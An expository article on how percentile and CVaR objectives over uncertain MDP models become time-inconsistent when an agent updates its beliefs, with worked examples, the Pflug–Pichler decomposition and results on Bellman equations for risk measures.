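# Time inconsistency of percentile and CVaR objectives over uncertain models

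## Percentile and CVaR objectives over uncertain models

An agent that plans many steps ahead needs a model of what each action is likely to lead to and what reward it will earn. The agent estimates this model from limited data, and several candidates usually fit. It can choose the plan that does best on average over the candidates. Where a bad result could do serious harm, as in medicine or disaster relief, researchers often prefer a criterion that puts more weight on the candidates under which a plan does badly. The percentile criterion maximises the performance that a plan reaches with a chosen probability. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a plan's average performance over a chosen fraction of the candidates, those under which it does worst. Both criteria can be time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent that learns something and applies the same criterion again may abandon the plan it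 first judged best.

### Models, policies and beliefs

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent aims for a large total reward, either over a fixed number of steps or over an unlimited run in which a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example. The state is the shop's information about a customer and the shopping cart, the action is the product to advertise next, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

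A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, so it can react to what the agent has learned about its environment.

The shop does not know in advance how customers respond to its suggestions. A model is one complete candidate for the transition probabilities and rewards. One model is true throughout, but the agent does not know which. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. To do this, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability of the observation under that model, then rescales so that the total is one. The result is the posterior. Suppose two models are equally likely, and a customer buys with probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. After one purchase the posterior probabilities are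 0.8 and 0.2, and after two they are about 0.94 and 0.06.

Planning with such beliefs has a neat formulation, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its state is the belief state, that is, the physical state s together with the posterior b. If the agent only wants to maximise expected reward, the value V of a belief state satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b′) }

The sum runs over next states s′. P_b is the transition probability averaged over the models with weights b, and b′ is the posterior after the agent sees the step from s to s′. Because b′ appears on the right-hand side, an action's value includes both its reward and the value of the information it brings. The drawback is that the number of possible belief states grows quickly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count up to S^t of them after t steps in an MDP with S states, which is nearly ten million for five states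 and ten steps.

### The percentile criterion

For a given policy π and model P, write ρ(π, P) for the return under the model: the expected total reward of π if P is true. Since the agent is unsure of P, the return of a fixed policy has a distribution over the posterior. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed choosing the policy by a low percentile of that distribution:

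maximise y over policies π and numbers y, subject to Pr[ρ(π, P) ≥ y] ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.05, y is the return that the policy reaches under models holding at least 95% of the posterior. In finance, this quantity is called value-at-risk (VaR). Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, note that ε = 0 gives the worst case and ε = 0.5 the median, and that a small positive value such as 0.05 is common.

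If a plan returns 0, 50, 100 and 100 under four equally likely models, its percentile at ε = 0.25 is 50, because it returns at least 50 under three of the four models and 100 under only two. Definitions of the quantile differ when a cumulative probability equals ε exactly, as it does here. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) uses the highest return that meets the constraint, which gives 50. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses the lower quantile, which gives 0. The two definitions agree when the posterior is smooth.

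The criterion is appealing partly because the obvious cautious alternative, planning for the worst model, is often too pessimistic to be useful. A Dirichlet posterior, the usual choice for unknown transition probabilities, rules out no transition probabilities. The worst model in it can therefore be arbitrarily bad, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the worst-case criterion useless in that setting. In an earlier conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, Delage and Mannor presented the percentile as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain MDP.

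The percentile criterion is also easy to explain to whoever must approve the plan. The number y is a lower bound on the true return that holds with probability 1 − ε, and Behzadian and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who finds it too low can collect more data before deploying anything. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the criterion to stocks of relief supplies. They work with costs instead of returns, so the percentile is a budget that covers the expected costs with, say, 95% probability.

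Delage and Mannor showed that computing the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Some special cases are easier. If the transitions are known and the rewards have a Gaussian distribution, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, for which efficient solvers exist. With a Dirichlet prior and plenty of data, a second-order approximation of the expected return leads to a nearly optimal policy. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz observe that finding one policy to use under a finite set of models is NP-hard even when the objective is the plain average, so part of the difficulty is unrelated to risk.

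The usual workaround is a robust MDP. The planner builds a set of models that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − ε, then optimises for the worst model in the set. This gives a lower bound on the percentile, but the bound can be loose. Lobo and colleagues give a one-step example with outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, a Dirichlet posterior with counts 10, 10 and 1, and ε = 0.2. With a standard set, the guaranteed return is only 0.025. They report a true percentile of 0.17, though an exact calculation gives about 0.15.

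### CVaR and the soft-robust criterion

A more basic weakness of the percentile is that it ignores both the mean return and how bad the tail is. If the return of 0 in the four-model example becomes −1,000, the percentile at ε = 0.25 is still 50, because it does not depend on the returns in the excluded quarter. It also stays at 50 if the two returns of 100 fall to 50. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) identify both faults in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* and propose a criterion built on CVaR instead.

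CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst α fraction of a distribution. At α = 1 it is the expectation, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. (Some authors use the confidence level 1 − α instead, so the mean of the worst 5% has level 0.95.) If four equally likely models give returns of 0, 50, 100 and 100, CVaR at 0.5 is the mean of 0 and 50, which is 25. Replacing the 0 with −1,000 lowers it to −475. When α falls between model boundaries, CVaR includes only part of one model's probability. At α = 0.4, it includes all of the first model's and three-fifths of the second's, which gives 18.75 for the original returns.

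There are two equivalent ways to write CVaR, and both matter for what happens when beliefs change. The threshold form, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

CVaR(Z) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − Z, 0)] / α }

Here Z is the uncertain return and b is a threshold. The formula subtracts the average shortfall below the threshold, divided by α, from the threshold itself. In the example with α = 0.5, a threshold of 50 has an average shortfall of 12.5, since only the first model's return is below 50, and the formula gives 50 − 12.5/0.5 = 25. Any threshold between 50 and 100 gives the same value, and no threshold gives more. Once a maximizing b is fixed, only an ordinary expectation remains.

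The reweighting form dispenses with the threshold:

CVaR(Z) = min over q of E_q[Z], where 0 ≤ q(i) ≤ p(i)/α for each model i and the q(i) sum to one

CVaR is thus the expected return under the most unfavourable reweighting of the models in which no model's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α. In the example, each model has probability 0.25, which can rise to at most 0.5. The worst reweighting puts 0.5 on the model with return 0 and 0.5 on the model with return 50, so the expected return is again 25. Which models gain weight depends on the plan being evaluated, so two plans can have quite different reweighted priors.

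The soft-robust criterion of Lobo and colleagues mixes CVaR with the plain average:

(1 − λ) · E[ρ(π, P)] + λ · CVaR[ρ(π, P)]

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The example plan has a mean of 62.5 and a CVaR of 25, so λ = 0.5 gives 43.75. The blend can also be written as a reweighting, in which each model's weight is between 1 − λ and 1 − λ + λ/α times its original probability. With λ and α both at 0.5, the worst-case weights are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. No model's weight falls to zero, so the good models affect the objective again.

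It is unclear whether CVaR over models is easier to optimise than the percentile. Lobo and colleagues show that the soft-robust problem is NP-hard, but their proof relies on the special case that reduces to plain averaging, so it shows little about the difficulty that CVaR itself adds. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) lists the complexity of CVaR-based formulations as unknown.

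Chen and Bowling, as summarised by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, approximate CVaR by drawing N models from the posterior, keeping the k under which the policy does worst, and averaging over those. The approximation is close for suitable choices of k and N. For a fixed number of steps, their method finds near-optimal policies in polynomial time for a class of criteria that includes CVaR but not the percentile. The running time grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the best policy may depend on the whole history.

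### Risk over models and risk over outcomes

The objectives so far apply the risk measure to the expected return ρ(π, P), which averages out the randomness within each model and leaves only uncertainty about the model. We call this CVaR over models. An alternative, CVaR of the total return, applies CVaR to the reward the agent actually collects, which varies both because the model is unknown and because the environment is random even when the model is known.

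CVaR over models and CVaR of the total return can differ a good deal. Suppose that, of the four models, the two with a return of 100 instead return either 0 or 200 with equal probability. Their expected returns do not change, so CVaR over models at level 0.5 is still 25. But the total return is now 0 with probability 1/2, with 1/4 from the first model and 1/4 from the two changed models. CVaR of the total return at level 0.5 is therefore 0.

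Rigter and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an automated taxi. The model uncertainty is about which roads are busy today, and the taxi reduces it by driving. Red lights are a matter of chance, which remains however much the taxi learns. A very late arrival usually results from both busy roads and red lights, so Rigter and colleagues chose the CVaR of the total return.

They also prove that CVaR of the total return equals the lowest expectation that an imagined adversary can bring about by making bad models more likely and by making bad transitions more likely within each model. Along any history, the product of the factors by which the adversary changes these probabilities may not exceed 1/α. If the adversary may change only the probabilities of the models, the result is CVaR over models. CVaR of the total return can therefore never exceed CVaR over models.

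Most of the literature on uncertain models uses the narrower quantity. Delage and Mannor, Chen and Bowling, and Meraklı and Küçükyavuz all average out chance first, as does the soft-robust criterion. Benyamine and colleagues do the same in their general framework, which includes the percentile and soft-robust criteria as special cases. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz defend the choice for problems that sum over many similar instances, such as stocks of many supply items, where chance largely cancels out but parameter errors do not. Work on CVaR in a single known MDP necessarily concerns the total return, because the model is not uncertain.

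### Static criteria, nested criteria and time consistency

The percentile, CVaR and the soft-robust blend are all static criteria, because the agent applies the risk measure once, to the outcome of the whole plan. With a nested criterion, the agent applies a risk measure at every step, to that step's reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. The Bayesian risk MDP, for example, uses a nested criterion on belief states.

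"Static" also has a second meaning in this literature. Lobo and colleagues call uncertainty static when the true model stays fixed, and dynamic when nature in effect draws a new model at each step. An agent can learn about the model, and so update its beliefs, only when the model is fixed. In their example of chemotherapy dosing, a patient's condition reveals something about how that patient responds to treatment, but a planner that assumes a new model at every step cannot use this information. Redrawing the model does make computation much easier in some cases.

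Such an agent's best plan today may not be its best plan tomorrow. Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, treat the agent as facing a family of optimisation problems, one for each time and state, where the state can include the agent's beliefs. Their Definition 1 requires that a plan which is optimal from some state at one time is also optimal from every state it can reach with positive probability, however small, at the next time. Applied at each step, this requirement keeps the initial plan optimal to the end. A form of problem is time-consistent only if the property holds for all rewards, states and transition probabilities, so a single counterexample is enough to show inconsistency.

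Their everyday example is a picnic. Under an inconsistent criterion, the best plan today, while the weather is uncertain, may be to pack for a picnic tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the best plan under the same criterion may be to stay at home whether it is sunny or raining, so the packing is wasted.

Time consistency has another meaning in the theory of risk measures. De Lara and Leclère, in *Time-Consistency*, distinguish consistency between successive evaluations of the same uncertain quantity from consistency between the solutions of successive optimisation problems. The second concerns plans, and the first does not guarantee it. Osogami and Morimura show this with a traveller who minimises expected travel time subject to a cap on the entropic risk measure, a logarithm of the average exponentiated delay. The traveller's problem is inconsistent in the second sense even though the risk measure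 is consistent in the first.

Many published formulations avoid time inconsistency because the agent plans only once. In Meraklı and Küçükyavuz's formulation, for instance, the agent selects a policy at the start and follows it over the whole horizon, whatever the true parameters are. Inconsistency becomes visible when an agent re-applies its criterion with the same risk level but an updated posterior. An agent that began by maximising CVaR at 0.5 maximises CVaR at 0.5 again, with the models weighted by its current posterior. Rewards it has already collected do not affect its choice, since they add the same constant to every remaining plan.

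Suppose an observation rules out the first of the four models. The other three, with returns of 50, 100 and 100, now have probability one third each. The worst half of the posterior is made up of probability one third from the model with return 50 and one sixth from the models with return 100, so CVaR at 0.5 rises from 25 to about 66.7. The two best models now have a third of the weight in the CVaR calculation, up from none before the observation.

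## How new evidence overturns the optimal plan

An agent can decide in advance what it will do after each possible observation, since it already knows what the posterior would then be. Even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly, it can later abandon that plan for two separate reasons. An observation can change which models make up the worst part of the distribution, and the initial evaluation averages over observations that the agent has yet to make.

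### A tail that moves

The four equally likely models are A, B, C and D. Before acting, the agent will learn from a signal whether the true model is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Under C and D, the agent earns 100 whatever it does. If the pair is A and B, it must choose between a gamble, which returns 0 under A and 50 under B, and a safe action, which returns 20 under both.

| Choice after bad news | A | B | C | D | CVaR at 0.5 before the signal | CVaR at 0.5 after bad news |
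|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Safe | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Before the signal, models A and B make up the worst half of the distribution under either plan. The gamble averages 25 over that half and the safe action averages 20, so the agent plans to gamble if the signal is bad. After a bad signal, A and B each have probability one half, so the worst half of the distribution is a single model. For the gamble, that model is A, where the return is 0. The safe action still scores 20, so the agent switches to it.

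The gamble was attractive because it returned 50 under B. While C and D were possible, B belonged to the worst half, so its 50 counted towards CVaR. With C and D ruled out, B is the better of the two remaining models, and its return no longer affects CVaR at 0.5. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) gives the same explanation for CVaR in general, that a constant level can lead to inconsistency because the outcomes that define the tail change from one decision stage to the next.

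The agent reverses its choice for any α between 5/12 and 5/6 (roughly 0.42 and 0.83), not just at α = 0.5. With a lower α it prefers the safe action both before and after the news, and with a higher α it prefers the gamble both times.

The percentile criterion fails in the same way. Before the signal, at ε = 0.25, the gambling plan scores 50 and the safe plan scores 20. After bad news, the gamble reaches 50 with probability 0.5, below the required 0.75, so it scores 0, while the safe action still scores 20. At exactly ε = 0.25, the initial ranking depends on which of two definitions of the quantile the agent uses, but the ranking reverses under both for any ε strictly between 0.25 and 0.5.

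Mixing the expectation into the objective keeps the agent from abandoning its plan only if the expectation gets most of the weight. Before the signal, the gamble is better on both parts of the soft-robust blend, with a mean of 62.5 against 60 and a CVaR of 25 against 20. After bad news, its mean is 25 and its CVaR is 0, so it scores 25(1 − λ), while the safe action scores 20. The agent therefore abandons the gamble whenever the expectation's weight, 1 − λ, is below 0.8. This threshold depends on the returns. If the safe action paid 24 instead of 20, the gamble would still be the best initial plan, but the threshold would rise to 0.96.

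Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, give such reversals as a main reason for not applying a risk measure just once to the posterior over models. They do not work through an example, but Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, do so for an environment that the agent knows fully. Their agent evaluates plans by their CVaR at α = 0.1. With probability 0.9 it collects 2, and with probability 0.1 it lands in a bad state, where it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. At the start, planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7, against 0 for planning to take the certain option. Once the agent is in the bad state, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the certain 0. The agent had no unknown model to learn about, but landing in the bad state changed its choice by ruling out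 the outcome of 2.

Gagne and Dayan call this way of choosing fixed CVaR. They take it from recent work in distributional reinforcement learning, where an agent learns the whole distribution of its returns, not just the mean. They also fitted it to the choices of 792 people in a task with two successive decisions, and allowing for risk aversion improved the fit for about 40% of them. Gagne and Dayan point out that the task is too simple to reveal the inconsistency, so it is unknown whether those people would also have broken their plans.

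Under hyperbolic discounting, the best-known source of broken resolutions, the passage of time is enough to change an agent's ranking of plans. In the four-model example, time alone has no effect. If the signal carried no information, the posterior and the best plan would both stay the same.

### The risk level implied by the plan

How far the later evaluation departs from the initial one can be calculated exactly. Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, proved a formula that splits CVaR according to the evidence the agent may receive. They work with losses and a confidence level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, restate it for rewards. Suppose that the agent has fixed its plan, that Z is the uncertain return, and that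 the signal takes the value s with probability p_s. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR_β(Z | s), with β = α·ζ_s / p_s

The sum runs over the possible signals. Each ζ_s is the share of the tail that falls on signal s, so the ζ_s are non-negative and sum to one. No β may exceed 1.

The formula follows from the reweighting form of CVaR. An imagined adversary can choose the worst weights in two steps, first setting the total weight ζ_s for the models that produce each signal s and then dividing that weight among them. The adversary can raise the probability of a model i from its prior p(i) to at most p(i)/α, so the model's share of the weight on s is at most p(i)/(α·ζ_s). The model's posterior probability after s is p(i)/p_s. The adversary can therefore multiply this posterior by at most p_s/(α·ζ_s), which equals 1/β, the cap that defines CVaR at level β.

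In the four-model example, α and p_s are both 0.5, so β equals ζ_s. The gambling plan's entire tail falls in the bad-news case, which makes ζ_s and β both 1. CVaR at level 1 is the expectation, so in the initial evaluation the agent is risk-neutral about what it does after bad news and compares an average of 25 with a certain 20. When it replans after the signal, it returns to level 0.5 and compares 0 with 20.

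Ties aside, β is also the probability, given the signal, that the agent's outcome falls in the worst α fraction of its original distribution. Before any signal, that probability is α by definition. Bad news in the four-model example raises it from 0.5 to 1, and landing in the bad state in Gagne and Dayan's example raises it from 0.1 to 1. To keep to its plan, an agent must adjust its risk level to match this probability. *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011) says that a risk profile that varies over time must replace the constant one.

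Hau and colleagues prove a similar formula for the percentile criterion. The agent can divide ε, the total probability of failure it permits, among the signals, and its guaranteed return is the lowest of the guarantees it obtains after each one. In the example with ε = 0.25, the best division assigns all of ε to the bad news. Since bad news has probability 0.5, the agent may then fail half the time after receiving it, and the gamble guarantees a return of 50 at that failure rate. An agent that re-plans after bad news lowers the permitted failure rate back to 0.25, and the gamble no longer guarantees 50.

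For CVaR, the formula is valid only for evaluating a plan that is already fixed. If the agent picks the best action separately for each signal and each possible risk level, and only then minimises over ζ, the result can be higher than any real plan achieves. Hau and colleagues show this with a counterexample. This matters for algorithms that carry the risk level as a state variable. The percentile version does not produce this overestimate.

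### Whether excluded models should matter

The risk level β oddly depends on returns under models that the agent has by then ruled out. Suppose that C and D return 10 instead of 100, with everything else in the example unchanged. The worst half of the gambling plan is now A and one of the models that return 10, with an average of 5. The worst half of the safe plan is C and D, with an average of 10. The agent therefore plans to play safe if the signal rules out C and D. After that signal, it has the same two actions, returns and posterior as in the original example, and the only difference is what it would have earned under C and D.

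Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2011), in *On the economic interpretation of time consistent risk averse dynamic stochastic programming*, discuss a principle from earlier work that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. They accept that an agent could stay consistent by following the equations of its original problem, but note that one could object that the objective it would then pursue at later stages makes no economic sense. Pflug and Pichler instead treat the initial objective as the standard, and argue that an agent that applies the same risk measure at every stage may reach "contradicting, conflicting, and even wrong decisions".

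The decomposition cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides accept its arithmetic. They differ on whether the agent should judge a later choice as part of the original plan or as a fresh problem. Formal definitions allow either view. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, define time consistency relative to the objective assigned to each later stage, and treat the natural choice of that objective as a separate question. They let the later objective depend on the data observed so far but not on the agent's own decisions. Levels taken from the decomposition can break that rule, because the position of the tail depends on the plan.

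### Caution after bad news, boldness after good

The average of the implied levels β, weighted by the probability of each signal, is always α. So if the plan implies a level above α after one signal, it must imply a level below α after another. Bad news here means a signal that raises the probability of ending up in the tail. An agent that re-plans at level α is more cautious than its original plan after bad news and bolder after good news.

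The bolder case uses the same four models and signal, but with α set to 0.75. The agent now earns 0 under A and B whatever it does. If the signal points to C and D, the agent can take a safe 40 or a gamble that returns 30 under C and 70 under D. Before the signal, the worst three-quarters of the distribution are A, B and the worse of the other two models. The safe plan scores (0 + 0 + 40)/3, or about 13.3, and the gambling plan scores (0 + 0 + 30)/3, or 10, so the agent plans to play safe.

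After good news, C and D each have probability one half. The worst three-quarters of that distribution contain all of C and half of D, so the gamble scores two-thirds of 30 plus one-third of 70, or about 43.3, while the safe action scores 40. The agent now gambles, although it had planned to take the safe action.

In the decomposition, bad news accounts for the largest share of the tail that the constraint permits, 0.5/0.75 or two-thirds, and its level is 1. Good news accounts for the remaining third, at a level of 0.75 × (1/3)/0.5 = 0.5. At that level the gamble is worth only its worse return, 30, so the safe action is better. The two levels average to 0.75, as the decomposition requires.

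When α is small, the tail may include no outcomes that follow good news. In the original example with α = 0.5, the agent could throw away 40 of the 100 it earns under C and D without changing the plan's CVaR of 25. The wasteful plan is therefore also optimal, but the agent will want to change it once good news arrives. This reflects indifference more than a reversal of preference, and breaking ties in CVaR by choosing the plan with the higher mean would prevent it. Tie-breaking would not prevent the reversals after bad news in the original example or after good news at α = 0.75, because there the agent strictly prefers its plan at first and strictly prefers a different one later.

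Pflug and Pichler give an example in which both kinds of drift occur at once. In the version below, their losses are subtracted from 100 to give returns, and α is 2/3. The two signals are equally likely, and each is followed by one of two equally likely returns.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Returns after signal 1 | 48 or 72 | 41 or 89 |
| Returns after signal 2 | 40 or 100 | 41 or 93 |
| CVaR at 2/3 before the signal | 51 | 53 |
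| CVaR at 2/3 after signal 1 | 54 | 53 |
| CVaR at 2/3 after signal 2 | 55 | 54 |
| CVaR at 5/6 after signal 1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| CVaR at 1/2 after signal 2 | 40 | 41 |

Today the agent prefers Y, but it can already work out that it will prefer X tomorrow, whichever signal it receives. Pflug and Pichler remove the conflict by replacing 2/3 with the levels that the decomposition implies, 5/6 after signal 1 and 1/2 after signal 2, so that Y comes out ahead in both cases. The two drifts do not cancel out, because X is the less variable plan after signal 1, when re-planning makes the agent more cautious, and the more variable one after signal 2, when re-planning makes it bolder, so both changes favour X. An agent that is certain to change its mind like this could also lose money on switching fees.

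The simple rule about good and bad news does not carry over to blends of expectation and CVaR. When an agent plans with a blend, its initial evaluation of what it does after signal s comes down to

(1 − λ) · p_s · E[Z | s] + λ · ζ_s · CVaR_β(Z | s)

Good news lowers ζ_s relative to p_s. This lowers the level β, which makes the CVaR term more cautious, but it also reduces that term's weight relative to the expectation, which makes the objective less cautious. If the weight falls to zero, the agent's plan after good news is risk-neutral.

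Rudloff and colleagues give an investment example in which the loss of weight is the stronger effect. An investor starts with wealth 1 and invests over two periods. In each period, a risky asset either doubles or halves in value with equal probability, while a safe asset keeps its value. The investor maximises an equal blend of expected final wealth and the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The two periods produce four equally likely scenarios, so the average of the worst 5% is the final wealth in the worst scenario.

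The best plan is to put half the money in the risky asset at first. If the asset halves, the investor is left with 0.75 and moves everything to safety. If it doubles, the investor has 1.5 and puts all of it in the risky asset, ending with either 3 or 0.75. Viewed from the start, this second bet does not lower the worst final wealth, because the first bet can already leave the investor with 0.75. But when the investor solves the problem again after the gain, the second bet lowers the worst final wealth from 1.5 to 0.75. The risky asset now scores half of 1.875 plus half of 0.75, about 1.31, and the safe asset scores 1.5, so the investor chooses the safe asset instead of following the plan.

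Rudloff and colleagues partly blame the plan, because it ignores risk aversion after a gain. They also suggest that the first decision is suboptimal if the investor will not carry out the rest of the plan, and the numbers support this. An investor who puts half the money at risk and then switches to the safe asset ends with 1.5 or 0.75, which scores about 0.94 on the original objective. Keeping everything in the safe asset throughout would have scored 1, and carrying out the plan about 1.03.

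### Averaging over signals not yet seen

In the examples with models A to D, the true model determined the signal. Evidence is usually noisier, and the same model can produce different observations. For CVaR over models and the percentile criterion, this noise adds a cause of reversal unrelated to a shifting tail.

Suppose there are two equally likely models and a signal that indicates the true one with probability 0.9, whichever it is. After seeing the signal, the agent can bet on either model, earning 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or take a safe 60. If the agent plans to bet on the model the signal indicates, it will be right 90% of the time under either model, so its expected return is 90 under each. Because these returns are equal, the CVaR over models is 90 at every level, as are the percentile and the soft-robust blend. The safe action returns only 60, so all three criteria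 favour following the signal.

If the signal indicates the first model, that model's posterior probability is 0.9, and a bet on it returns 100 if it is correct and 0 if the second model is. The CVaR of the bet is 100(α − 0.1)/α for α above 0.1 and 0 for smaller α. At α = 0.2, for example, it is 50. The bet beats the safe 60 only when α exceeds 0.25, and by symmetry the same holds if the signal indicates the second model. An agent that re-plans with α below 0.25 therefore takes the safe action after either signal and earns 60 under both models, whereas its original plan would have earned 90 under both.

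Under the percentile criterion, the agent also retreats for any ε below 0.1, including the common choice of 0.05. After the signal, the bet has a mean of 90 and a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1, so an agent using a soft-robust blend of the two retreats when the weight on the mean is below two-thirds.

The optimal plan changes because the criterion treats the signal's 10% error rate differently before and after the signal arrives. Beforehand, a misleading signal is a chance event within each model. The criterion first computes the expected return under each model, which averages over these errors before the risk measure is applied. Once the agent has seen a particular signal, the same 10% is the probability that the other model is true. This is uncertainty about the model, so the risk measure applies to it in full. A moving tail cannot explain the change, since the two signals are equally likely and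 mirror images of each other, and neither is bad news.

In symbols, the return of a plan π under a model P is an average over the signals that P might produce:

ρ(π, P) = Σ P(s) · ρ(π, P | s)

Here ρ(π, P | s) is the return under P once the agent has seen s. Before the signal, a good result after one signal can offset a poor result after another, but an agent that replans after the signal considers only one term of the sum. The general framework of Benyamine and colleagues has this structure for any risk measure.

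The amount of caution needed to produce a reversal depends on how noisy the signal is. The figures below use the same bet and the same safe 60.

| Accuracy of the signal | Return of following it, under each model | The agent refuses the bet after the signal if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.025 |

The reversal affects the widest range of agents when the signal is only moderately reliable, because that leaves the most randomness to average out. A perfect signal leaves none, so the conflict disappears. Collecting more evidence before betting has much the same effect as improving the signal. If two independent signals of accuracy 0.9 agree, the posterior rises to about 0.988, and only an agent with α below about 0.03 would refuse the bet.

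The agent can avoid this kind of reversal by using the CVaR of the total return, as Rigter and colleagues do. This objective does not change when the 10% moves from chance within a model to uncertainty about the model. Following the signal yields 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, whether evaluated before or after the signal arrives. At α = 0.2 the CVaR of this distribution is 50, so the agent chooses the safe 60 from the outset and never switches. It therefore never plans to earn the expected return of 90. This objective does not, however, prevent reversals caused by a moving tail. In the four-model example, there is no chance within the models, so the two versions of CVaR coincide and the agent still abandons its gamble.

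The two kinds of reversal also differ in how easy the agent's change of mind is to defend. In the four-model example, switching to the safe action raises the return from 0 to 20 if A is true and lowers it from 50 to 20 if B is true. Someone who cares enough about A can reasonably prefer that. With the noisy signal, switching lowers the return from 90 to 60 under both models, so no weighting of the models can justify it. A defence would have to rely on the cases in which the signal is wrong, where an agent that follows it gets nothing and a cautious one still gets 60. CVaR over models can't support that defence because it averages over those outcomes before it measures risk.

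## Which criteria remain consistent under updating

An agent that maximises expected reward never abandons its plan in this way. Before a signal s arrives, it values a plan at

E[Z] = Σ p_s · E[Z | s]

The sum has one term per signal, each with a positive weight, and the agent can choose its action after each signal separately. The plan with the highest total therefore also has the highest expectation after every signal, which is all the agent considers when it re-plans. In the noisy-signal example, following the signal is worth 90 both before and after it arrives.

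The literature on cautious criteria often conflates time consistency with the existence of a Bellman equation on physical states. Such an equation gives the value of each physical state in terms of the values of the states that can follow, with no record of what the agent has learned. It makes plans much easier to compute, but a criterion can be time consistent without one.

### Bellman equations on physical states

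Benyamine and colleagues work out which risk measures allow such an equation. In their set-up, the agent knows the rewards and the discount factor γ, but has only a probability distribution over the transition probabilities. A risk measure ρ (which can be the expectation, the percentile, CVaR or the worst case) turns the distribution of returns under the models into a single number.

The analysis covers both a true model that stays fixed throughout (static transition kernels) and one that is redrawn at every step (resampled kernels).

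Take a policy that depends only on the current state, and let V(s) be ρ applied to its return from state s. Condition 1 requires that

V(s) = ρ( Σ P(s′ | s) · [r + γ · V(s′)] )

for every state s. The sum runs over next states s′, r is the reward for the step, and P(s′ | s) is the uncertain transition probability under the policy. The future values V(s′) enter as plain numbers. Condition 2 requires the same of the optimal value, with a maximum over policies in front of ρ.

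A risk measure passes the test only if the equation holds in every MDP where the transition probabilities at different states are independent of each other (product structure) and any mixture of two possible models is also possible (convex support). Both restrictions make the test easier to pass, and without them even the worst-case measure can fail.

Even the expectation fails to satisfy the Bellman equation with static kernels, as a two-state example shows. An agent in Start earns 1 at each step, then stays there with an unknown probability X, uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise moves permanently to End, where it earns nothing. There is only one action, and γ is 1/2. For a given X, the return is 1 + X/2 + X²/4 + …, or 1/(1 − X/2). Its average over X is 2 log 2, about 1.386, but the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 1 + ½ · ½ · 2 log 2, which equals 1 + (log 2)/2, or about 1.347.

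The equation gives too low an expected value because it multiplies the average probability of staying by the average value of staying. A high X raises both, so the average of the product exceeds the product of the averages. Resampling the kernels removes this correlation, and the expectation then satisfies the equation with a value of 4/3. The worst case satisfies the equation with or without resampling. It sets X to 0, so the value is 1 and the equation gives 1 + ½ · 0 · 1 = 1. The best case sets X to 1 and gives 2 on both sides.

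In general, few other risk measures remain consistent. Theorem 4.4 covers risk measures that are law-invariant (they depend only on the probability distribution of the return) and monotone (a return at least as high under every model never scores lower). With static kernels, only the worst case and the best case satisfy either consistency condition. With resampled kernels, the expectation does too. Theorem 4.5 replaces monotonicity with a form of continuity, under which small changes in the quantiles of the return have small effects on its score. This excludes the worst and best cases, since an outcome of tiny probability can determine either, and leaves only the expectation for resampled kernels and no risk measure for static ones.

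The proof starts by using one small MDP to show that ρ must have two algebraic properties. Because discounting multiplies a future return by a constant, ρ must scale by the same constant. Because a step can lead to two states with independent uncertainties, ρ must also be additive, meaning that the score of a sum of independent returns is the sum of their scores. CVaR scales correctly but is not additive. At α = 0.5, two independent returns, both uniform between 0 and 1, have a CVaR of 1/4 each, but their sum has a CVaR of 2/3 rather than the 1/2 that additivity requires. The CVaR of the sum is higher because diversification reduces risk.

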